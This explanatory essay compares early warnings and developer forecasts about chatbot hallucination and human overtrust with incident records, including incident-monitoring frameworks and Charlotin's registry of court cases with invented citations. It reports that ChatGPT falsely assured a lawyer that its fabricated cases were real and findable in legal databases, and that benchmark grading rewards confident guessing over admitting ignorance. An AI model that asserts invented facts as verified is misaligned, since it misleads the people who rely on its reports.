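# How warnings about overtrusted AI compare with the documented record of incidents

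## What overtrust means and how a warning can be scored

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since about 2021, critics have warned that such programs state falsehoods fluently and that people would trust them anyway, in courts, medicine, journalism and government. Some developers predicted that the falsehoods would be nearly gone by 2025. Enough time has passed to compare both predictions with the record of incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused harm, contributed to it or nearly did.

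A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. It usually causes harm only when someone overtrusts the model, meaning that they rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants. Most researchers call this overreliance. Hallucination and overtrust have different causes, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

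### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text that doesn't label statements as true or false. With enough examples, it learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. If the text mentions that birthday once or never, the model learns what a birthday looks like but almost nothing about which of 365 dates is correct. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

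The paper turns this intuition into a lower bound. The model is used to sort a set of statements, half valid and half errors, and any statement it rates as probable enough counts as valid. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it missorts these statements, apart from two correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because the number that appear once is a good gauge of how many are missing from the data altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

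Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but the grading works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, though it made almost three times as many errors. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

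Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. They tested this on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer aiming for accuracy would drop it. When each error was penalised by one point, the same safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. The scoring rule therefore decides which fixes look worthwhile. It remains unclear whether models trained under the new rule would be more reliable in ordinary use, since users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

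The theory fits least well for invented references, the errors that matter most for courts. Published works appear many times in journals, catalogues and curricula vitae, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database. Web search does not remove the problem, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find the answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a model may also misrepresent a real source it cites.

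OpenAI argues, however, that hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer, and the *Nature* paper reports that rates have fallen substantially since the early models. It was therefore reasonable to forecast fewer errors per answer, though the effect on harm depends on the reader.

### Why readers accept them

Overtrust is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone can doubt a chatbot and still use its answer to save time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that user error or a wish to avoid responsibility can produce the same behaviour. A judge's finding that a lawyer filed an invented case therefore establishes that the lawyer relied on it, but may not establish why.

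Overtrust partly overlaps with an older term, automation bias, which is the measured tendency of people to accept a machine's wrong advice or miss an error it did not flag. Psychologists studied it in aviation and healthcare long before chatbots. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, which calls accepting wrong advice a commission error and missing an unflagged error an omission error. Experiments have found both, including among people using prescribing software, as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's nonexistent case into a brief makes a commission error, while one who asks a chatbot to check a brief and misses a mistake because the chatbot didn't flag it makes an omission error.

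Fluency is the most familiar reason for the lapse. *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* describes a halo effect, in which readers take good presentation as a sign that the content is true. Polish and knowledge often go together in people, but a language model can write polished prose without the knowledge to match, because it can learn the patterns of good prose but not one-off facts.

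A good record on easy cases makes overtrust worse. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear so often in the training text. A user who has seen fifty correct answers of that kind has learned little about how the model will do on an obscure appeal court ruling. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to judge from a model's successes in one area how it would perform in another. In clinics, overreliance can set in once a tool has proved efficient, according to *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*.

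The time needed to check an output also matters. Anyone can look up a citation quickly, as *Ten simple rules* notes, but checking a summary of a long article or a meeting takes far longer, and much of the tool's appeal was the time it saved. If the chatbot gives no source, the reader has nothing to check against. This difference also affects the historical record, because an opponent or a judge can also check a citation more easily than a summary.

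*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) combines the two steps in one number by multiplying the rate at which a model makes confident errors by the rate at which people rely on confident answers. The product was nearly 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Reducing the rate of confident errors does not guarantee a lower product. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to spot as models improve. If a model errs half as often but readers miss twice as large a share of its errors, the risk per use is unchanged. They also concede that evidence of harm from overreliance is still thin and that the known cases are often isolated, partly, they say, because there are no good ways to measure it. They may be right, but the evidence would also be thin if the harm were small.

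### What a count of incidents measures

The harms that critics named could have had one of three outcomes. They may have grown as warned, in number or in frequency per use. They may have stayed contained, still occurring but in a small share of uses that is steady or falling. Or they may have shifted to other failures, as when a model invents fewer court cases but misdescribes more real ones.

A rising number of reports fits all three. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why: a raw count mixes the harm done per use, the amount of use, and the chance that somebody notices and reports the harm. The amount of use they call exposure, which here means the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, such as the number of AI-assisted court filings. In simplified form:

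recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm enters the record

The last factor is easy to underrate. Before a harm appears in a public database, somebody must detect it, recognise AI as a cause, write it down and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fit its definitions. Databases tend to capture sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual and miss most slow or diffuse harm. Self-driving cars give an idea of how many incidents go unrecorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 incidents involving them between July 2014 and February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Companies must report crashes to the American road-safety regulator, which logged 537 in 2024 alone. The two sources differ in scope, but hardly by enough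 to explain that gap.

Mistakes from overtrusting AI are unusually likely to be caught in court. A fabricated citation sits in a filed document, the other side has a strong reason to look it up, and the judge may write down what happened. A wrong line in a clinical summary can pass through a hospital without anyone connecting it to software. Courts should therefore produce more recorded cases than hospitals, regardless of which suffers more harm.

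Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database. They found that the number of incidents involving overreliance rose through 2025, while their share of all entries stayed fairly steady. This share compares overreliance with other reported AI failures, but it doesn't show whether a single use became safer, because the total counts reported incidents rather than uses.

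### The monitoring framework

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their method from epidemiology, which has long dealt with patchy reporting and populations of unknown size. The analyst begins with a monitoring question in four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For courts, the question might be how many filings in American federal courts (subject) prepared with AI (opportunity) contain a fabricated citation (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe). Changing any part can change the answer. For instance, filings by people who represent themselves may show a different trend from filings by law firms.

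Next the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is direct measurement by an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or, as a last resort, asks experts for a range. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum for the harm estimate.

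The direction of the two trends then gives the class.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Keep current measures |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends too uncertain to call | | Better data |

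Suppose courts receive 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and find fabricated citations in 100 of them. Two years later they receive 60,000 and find fabricated citations in 300. The count has tripled, but exposure, the number of AI-assisted filings, has grown sixfold. The rate has therefore halved, from 1% to 0.5%, and the class is Mitigating. Judges still have 200 more bad filings to deal with than they did two years earlier. Mengesha and colleagues warn that total harm can be large and growing even when the label is Mitigating.

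The result depends as much on how many bad filings courts detect as on the denominator. No one formally reports that AI helped with a brief, so the 60,000 would in practice be an estimate. If the true figure were 30,000, the rate would be unchanged from the first year, and at 20,000 it would have risen to 1.5%, which is Escalating. If courts noticed every bad filing in the first year but only one in four in the later one, the 300 recorded cases would stand for 1,200, and the rate would have doubled to 2%.

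Real data can follow the same pattern. By the framework's count, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. A simulation over combinations of these estimates, each with a margin of error, gives a 91% probability of Mitigating. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from company milestones, so that probability depends on the margins chosen. The framework's main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, also came out as Mitigating, but with less confidence.

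The method treats trends as more reliable than levels, on the assumption that a steady bias in reporting cancels out between two periods. That assumption is doubtful for hallucinations, because judges who have read about invented cases probably look harder for them. Some of the growth in any court count will therefore come from closer checking. A full analysis under this method should also subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes, such as the mistakes people make unaided, but figures for that are even rarer.

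### Four verdicts

A class describes a trend, while a verdict records whether a particular prediction came true, which depends on what the critic claimed. In the invented example, a critic who predicted more fabricated citations in court was right and one who predicted a rising share of bad filings was wrong, though both predictions were checked against the same numbers.

A prediction is borne out if what it described happened at roughly the place, time and size it gave. It is partly borne out if only part of it came true. For example, an optimist who predicted that the error rate would fall and fabricated citations would end by the later year would have been right only about the error rate. A prediction is not borne out if the record suggests that the event did not happen and would probably have shown it if it had. An empty database does not meet that condition, because a lack of recorded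 incidents is only an absence of evidence, as Abraham and colleagues rightly treat it.

The remaining verdict is "cannot be scored," which applies when a prediction specifies no measurable outcome or no source can settle it. This verdict is narrower than Unclassifiable. A single court decision can confirm a warning that lawyers would cite invented cases in court filings. But testing whether such filings became more common per use requires an estimate of how often lawyers use AI, which courts do not routinely collect.

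## What critics and developers predicted between 2021 and 2024

Scoring a prediction requires knowing what its author expected, by when, and what evidence would settle it. Few of the best-known statements about hallucination and overtrust include all three. Critics mostly predicted harm without giving a deadline, while developers mostly predicted that models would make fewer errors by a set date. Some famous disagreements are therefore weaker than they look, because errors per answer can fall while total harm grows.

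### Warnings from before ChatGPT

More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* why people would overtrust such a program. They wrote mainly about the growing size of language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices in their training text. But they also argued that people tend to find meaning where there is none, and that this can mislead the public into taking a model's output as meaningful. The harms they list in their introduction are mainly derogatory language and discrimination by people whose prejudices the model's output reinforces. They did not predict when harms would occur or how often. A lawyer who cites a case invented by a chatbot fits their account of overtrust, but their introduction does not list that kind of harm.

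*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (December 2021), a survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, names medicine and law as sensitive subjects. In its medical example, a person with a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision asks whether their health is at risk. The model replies that they are probably just hungover, though these are symptoms of an aneurysm and call for an ambulance. In the survey's account, harm occurs when a user believes bad information from the model and acts on it. A true answer that omits something critical can be just as misleading as a false one. Harm can also occur in less sensitive subjects. For example, a driver abroad who trusts a wrong answer about traffic rules might cause a crash.

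Weidinger and colleagues classed this as an "observed risk", meaning one that was already well documented. The research they cite on wrong medication doses dates from 2016 and 2018. Their warning was therefore well grounded, but it was fairly weak as a forecast. They wrote that such harm "can" or "may" occur, which a single confirmed case would prove correct. A reader in 2021 could not have told from the warning whether to expect ten cases or a hundred thousand.

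### Marcus on misinformation, Stack Overflow and deaths

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has probably made more public forecasts about language models than any other critic. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he wrote in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". He argued that the models were unreliable, anyone could automate them, and they cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, but a propagandist could now own a custom model outright for less than $500,000. He expected governments to attack social media with machine-written text and scammers to build rings of fake websites.

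Most of Marcus's warning concerns deliberate deception. He wrote that a model's hallucinations are a virtue for a propagandist. Evidence of machine-written propaganda would support this warning, but it wouldn't show that anyone had relied too much on a chatbot they consulted in good faith. Marcus also gave no way to measure the wave he predicted. The number of false articles could rise a hundredfold with little change in how many people believe them.

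Marcus's warning about Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is more specific. The site had just temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Marcus called the threat existential. If worthless answers flooded the site, he argued, programmers would stop visiting, its archive of over 30 million questions and answers would lose its value, and the site would die. He thought the site might persuade its users to stop posting such answers, and he set no deadline for his prediction. The cause matters as much as the outcome, because the site could also shrink much as he feared if programmers left because they preferred to ask a chatbot, and bad answers would not be the reason.

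Marcus made his clearest forecast the same month, in a list of predictions for 2023 in *WIRED*. He predicted that the year would bring the first death linked to a chatbot, perhaps by suicide. He had written the passage in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The forecast has a deadline and an event that an outsider could recognise, but it leaves the link to the chatbot loosely defined. Marcus had expected causality to be murky, so the fairest reading is that he predicted a death that people would publicly tie to a chatbot, not one that a chatbot provably caused.

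In April 2023, after reports of such a death in Belgium, Marcus wrote that he expected more incidents like it, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". He cited the speed at which companies were deploying chatbots and the near absence of regulation. This time he named no deadline. "Incidents like this" might cover only deaths or every serious mental health crisis, and because he wrote "perhaps", a low count would not clearly prove him wrong. In the same essay he predicted, without hedging, that incompetent advice from chatbots would do "real harm to mental and physical health". He still ranked this below misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs as a danger to society.

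The following month Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Marcus told the senators that these systems would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale and that democracy was under threat. He also warned of bad medical advice. The testimony brought his December warning to a much larger audience, but he did not say when the harms would occur or how to measure them.

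### Whether models would stop making things up

The most quoted optimistic forecast came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI. In June 2023 he posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reproduces the replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote "Bet?", and Marcus said he had already offered to bet $25,000. Marcus later added that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" still allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Marcus thought nobody who supplies news or medical information could be allowed to invent things that often.

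That definition comes from Suleyman's opponent, so it deserves some caution. It also doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of. The error rate of OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for instance, is 26% of all questions but 54% of those it answered. Both figures would presumably be much lower on easier questions. The date is also ambiguous, because "by 2025" might mean the start or the end of that year. The two men didn't agree a bet, which would have required them to settle these points in advance.

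Suleyman later sounded more cautious about a slightly different task, acting on a user's behalf, which requires a model's output to match a command exactly. After becoming head of AI at Microsoft, he said that models would need two more generations and up to 100 times more computing power to do this consistently, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*. A model could fall short of that standard and still rarely invent facts.

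Altman made his forecast in the same month as Suleyman, at a university in New Delhi, where he also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, asked him about hallucinations. Altman replied that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", which means between December 2024 and June 2025. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*, describes the reply as optimism rather than an outright commitment. Almost any large fall in error rates would satisfy the "better place" forecast. Altman also said that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations by then. That claim is much bolder because it depends on public attention, and it fails if people are still arguing about hallucinations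 in mid-2025, however rare they have become.

Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper, gave O'Brien the opposing view that August. "This isn't fixable," she said, because the technology does not match the uses that companies propose for it. She said a language model always makes things up and is correct only by chance. She allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often, but predicted that the remaining failures would probably be more obscure and therefore harder for readers to notice.

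Bender's and Altman's predictions about error rates are compatible, because a model that errs a tenth as often would be much better but still not fixed. If "fixed" means no errors at all, only a model that never hallucinates could prove Bender wrong. A question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, was based on her remark, and its creator was to judge the answer. At one point before it closed, traders put the chance at 8%. Her forecast about noticing errors is more useful, partly because it could turn out false. To test it, researchers would need to show people output from older and newer models and compare the share of errors they catch.

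Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop and had been a research intern at Google, gave the most technical argument for optimism. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports his remarks at a conference on 16 April 2024. Habib said that a model is surprisingly well calibrated before developers train it on human preferences, meaning its confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is true, but that this training undoes the calibration. He concluded that the knowledge was already in the model and that developers only had to preserve it, which he said would take them less than a year.

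Calibration does not guarantee truthfulness, however, because a calibrated model that is 60% confident is wrong four times in ten. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived is tightest for well-calibrated models. Calibration provides a usable signal of when to decline, so Habib's plan needed developers to build models that act on that signal. His wording also leaves a gap, because a method that worked in a laboratory by April 2025 would have made the problem solvable, but solving it would have required changing the chatbots that people use.

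Habib thought careful design could keep harm small even if models went on hallucinating. He argued that people are used to software that tolerates errors, such as search engines that return a list of links instead of one answer and some chatbots that give citations. An Air Canada customer had bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly promised a partial refund later. Habib called the episode "completely avoidable" and blamed poor testing and a chatbot given too much freedom. Air Canada told Royle that the chatbot was older than generative AI and did not use AI. If so, it was a poor example for either side. Habib's forecast was about products and the people who deploy them, so a fall in error rates would not test it.

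Gordon Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, predicted that 2024 would be the year in which models "begin to stop" making things up. Any clear improvement during the year would satisfy that prediction. Crovitz argued that businesses and governments would pay for trustworthy answers, whereas social media companies had earned money from falsehoods that held people's attention. When NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with known false news claims, the chatbots repeated them between 80% and 98% of the time. Crovitz pointed to Microsoft's chatbot as evidence that access to reliable data helps, and disclosed that the data was licensed from NewsGuard.

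Some forecasts are too loose or too poorly documented to test. Bill Gates wrote in July 2023 that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", which sets no deadline to test the forecast against. Marcus recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would disappear within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (The Star, 2025) includes only Marcus's account of this. Not every sceptical forecast was about false statements. In January 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would disappoint everyone that year, as Fortune (2024) reported, but he meant that it would take jobs without the expected productivity gains.

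### How people would respond

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, hoped in May 2023 that people would learn to check what models told them, even if the models kept inventing things. That month, a New York court discovered that lawyers suing the airline Avianca had filed cases invented by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's interface already warned users about inaccurate information, but Willison argued in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023) that users ignore such warnings and respond to stories. He suspected that this story would spread widely and hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake.

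This forecast concerns only overtrust and is compatible with any rate of hallucination. It is also tentative, with no deadline and no figure for "a lot" of lawyers. A count of later court cases cannot settle it without an estimate of how many lawyers used chatbots. Willison judged himself more harshly in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), where he called his assumption naive.

Others doubted that the harm would be large. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered critics by saying that nobody could show any victims of language models. This was weak evidence about future harm, because the means of finding victims were poor. The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued more carefully in October 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The supply of false content, they argued, already far exceeded what people consumed,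 and demand limited its reach, so making falsehoods easier to produce or more polished would change little.

This argument directly addresses Marcus's warning of a tidal wave of misinformation, but it hardly applies to the lawyer or the patient. Someone who seeks out a false news story usually wants what it offers, whereas a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents wants real ones. Low demand for falsehood therefore doesn't protect the lawyer from invented cases.

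### The terms side by side

Only Marcus's forecast of a first death has both a deadline and an event that most people would recognise if it happened. Suleyman, Altman, Habib and Crovitz gave dates but no agreed test of error, so anyone scoring their forecasts must choose one, and that choice may decide the result. Several of the warnings have neither a date nor a threshold.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Subject | What would count as fulfilment |
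|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | The public may take machine text as meaningful and suffer harm | None | Overtrust and harm | Cases of harm from trusting such text |
| Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 | False information in medicine or law can cause material harm | None | Harm | One confirmed case in either field |
| Marcus, December 2022 | A "tidal wave of misinformation" | None | Harm, mostly deliberate | No measure given |
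| Marcus, December 2022 | A flood of bad answers would kill Stack Overflow | None | Harm | Collapse of the site because of bad answers |
| Marcus, December 2022 | A first death linked to a chatbot | End of 2023 | Harm | A death publicly tied to a chatbot |
| Marcus, April 2023 | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of such incidents | None | Harm | At least several hundred comparable incidents |
| Marcus, May 2023 | Persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, and a threat to democracy | None | Harm, mostly deliberate | No measure given |
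| Willison, May 2023 | The Avianca case would make many lawyers careful | None | Overtrust | Fewer invented cases per AI-assisted filing |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucinations "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Model error | Errors in at most 20% of cases, by Marcus's account |
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucinations much reduced | December 2024 to June 2025 | Model error | A large fall in error rates |
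| Altman, June 2023 | People no longer talk about hallucinations | December 2024 to June 2025 | Public attention | Little public discussion of them |
| Bender, August 2023 | Hallucination is not fixable | None | Model error | Models continue to hallucinate |
| Bender, August 2023 | Remaining errors are harder to notice | None | Overtrust | Readers catch a smaller share of errors |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier, October 2023 | Little added harm from AI misinformation | None | Harm, mostly deliberate | No marked rise in its reach or effect |
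| Crovitz, for 2024 | Models "begin to stop" making things up | End of 2024 | Model error | A clear fall in false answers |
| Habib, April 2024 | Hallucination is solvable "within a year" | April 2025 | Model error | A working method or, read strictly, reliable chatbots |

### The problem of counting only the hits

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, Marcus counts the *WIRED* forecast among his "on-target predictions" and recalls earlier warnings about misinformation and online scams that he considers fulfilled. He may well be right about each of them. But anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right, so a list of successes that the forecaster compiles afterwards cannot show how often his predictions fail.

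Marcus's opponents can instead select the cases that went against him. Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reviews the easy problems Marcus used to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In 2020 Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and two years later GPT-3 could do most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and within a year GPT-4 could do most of those. This is strong evidence that he underestimated the pace of progress, but weaker evidence against his broader conclusion that more data does not produce trustworthy intelligence, since a model can solve every problem on an old list and still cite a court case that doesn't exist.

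People also count successful predictions selectively in fields other than AI. The software engineer Dan Luu, who has scored futurists' predictions by hand, reports that admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil cite 86% accuracy for a set of predictions of which only 7% were correct. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu adds that the biologist Paul Ehrlich took credit for foreseeing global warming but seldom acknowledged that the famines he had predicted never came. Vagueness can protect a forecaster just as well, and Luu found most of the futurist Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score.

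Luu's main subject in 2026 was Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic. In November 2024 Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu compared this with Meta's accounts, in which revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Many of Zitron's other predictions were impossible to falsify or not yet due. Luu scores the reasoning separately from the outcome, because someone can be right by luck or wrong for sensible reasons. This scoring takes time, but readers can check every step.

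Scoring everything a person has published is one way to avoid selection bias. Dave Goldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, attempted this for the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Goldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 claims and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and was most accurate when he was specific and technical.

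Goldblatt shared some results by topic on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. The models rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, or about 68, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI as contradicted. Marcus's claim that deep learning, the technique behind language models, was "hitting a wall" had the most evidence against it, and he repeated it more often as the contradictions accumulated. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy figure a distraction.

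The method has serious weaknesses, and Goldblatt conceded several of them in the same discussion. In one of his two analyses, ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents from AI companies as a conservative cross-check. The published figures came from the other, in which Claude judged each claim and stored a verdict without its reasons or sources. One reader picked out the claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and potentially cause deaths, which Claude had marked as supported without explanation. Goldblatt agreed that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict. He also had no good answer to the objection that language models were judging claims about language models, including claims about their own reliability.

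Even if every verdict were correct, it would still be unclear which claims to count. Another reader found that many of the supported claims were vague or obvious, such as the remark that a cat in a picture should not have a human hand. A simple tally gives that remark the same weight as a forecast of hundreds of deaths. Many entries are not forecasts. The Tesla claim, for example, describes the present, and its time-horizon field is empty. Claims about a bubble are forecasts, but they set no deadline, so the lack of a crash so far does not refute them.

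The dataset is still useful as a public list that people can search and spot-check, and a large gap between topics is probably meaningful when both analyses find it. The 57% figure is the share of Marcus's claims about hallucination that a language model scored as correct. It combines his claims about model error with his forecasts of harm, and nobody can compare it with a figure for Altman or Suleyman until someone scores all of their claims the same way.

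## Court decisions that found invented citations

The case behind Willison's forecast began when a man named Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee years earlier. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because the time limit had passed (Hackaday, 2023). Mata's lawyer responded with a brief citing earlier decisions under which the limit did not apply.

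ChatGPT had invented at least six of the cited decisions. The lawyer who did the research had 30 years' experience. He used the chatbot because his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT itself whether they were fake. In the exchange, reproduced in Slashdot's *Lawyer 'Greatly Regrets' Relying on ChatGPT*, it answered that they were real and that he could find them in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases.

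In Mata v. Avianca, the airline's lawyers could not find the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited. When the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers went back to ChatGPT to generate the opinions, then filed those too. At a hearing in June 2023, two lawyers blamed ChatGPT for tricking them (Fortune, 2023). Two weeks later, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 for citing the invented cases and then standing by them. He found bad faith, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

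Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as an example. Westlaw and Lexis then copied its full text into their databases, with links to other nonexistent cases, and took a few days to remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes these events and reports that only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, as a warning.

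### How a case enters Charlotin's registry

*Mata* became the famous case, but the registry of AI hallucination cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has four earlier entries from 2023. Three of them, from Western Australia, Manchester and Maine, involve people without a lawyer.

Charlotin started the registry in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in law. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). For the first six months he gave four or five interviews a week, which counts against Altman's forecast that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations by mid-2025.

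Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but he includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls this a judgement call. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

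An invented case never enters the registry if the judge quietly disregards it or the parties settle before anyone checks the brief. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so an entry does not necessarily mean that the court punished anyone.

Two other counts suggest that the registry is about the right size for what it covers. Westlaw and Lexis put a notice on decisions that discuss citations probably invented by AI. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis had 889 such decisions and Westlaw had 797 on 5 June 2026, while Charlotin had 1,058 American cases at the start of that month. But all three counts rely on published decisions, so they all miss invented citations that no published decision discusses.

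### Growth since 2025

On 25 May 2025, Willison noted 116 cases, 20 of them from that month. In July, Derek Jones, a software engineer, recorded 212 in a mailing list message. Later totals come from the registry itself, Robert, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Total cases | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 1.8 |
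| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Percentage growth had slowed well before the daily figure fell. The total grew almost sevenfold in the ten months to May 2026, then by half in the next five months. But the totals count cases by the date Charlotin added them, which may be months after the court's decision, so a rise could reflect more searching or more such decisions.

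Charlotin's quarterly figures are more useful. As of late November, he had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These figures apparently go by the date of the decision. He added 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters.

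The counts for recent quarters are therefore still rising, and some of the decline will disappear. The third quarter needs 86 more cases to match the first, which is possible but seems a lot to find after the fact. The fourth quarter is too recent to interpret. Courts are also slow to rule. In one Delaware dispute, the judge ruled in November 2026 on a brief that the other side had challenged in January. A fall in decisions this autumn may reflect what people filed in the spring.

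If the fall in these decisions holds up, it would be unusually informative, because interpreting it doesn't require an exact count of AI-assisted filings. The number of those filings is almost certainly rising, so fewer with invented citations would mean a lower rate, and Mengesha and colleagues would class the trend as Mitigating. This inference fails only if courts have become worse at noticing invented cases or less inclined to write about them.

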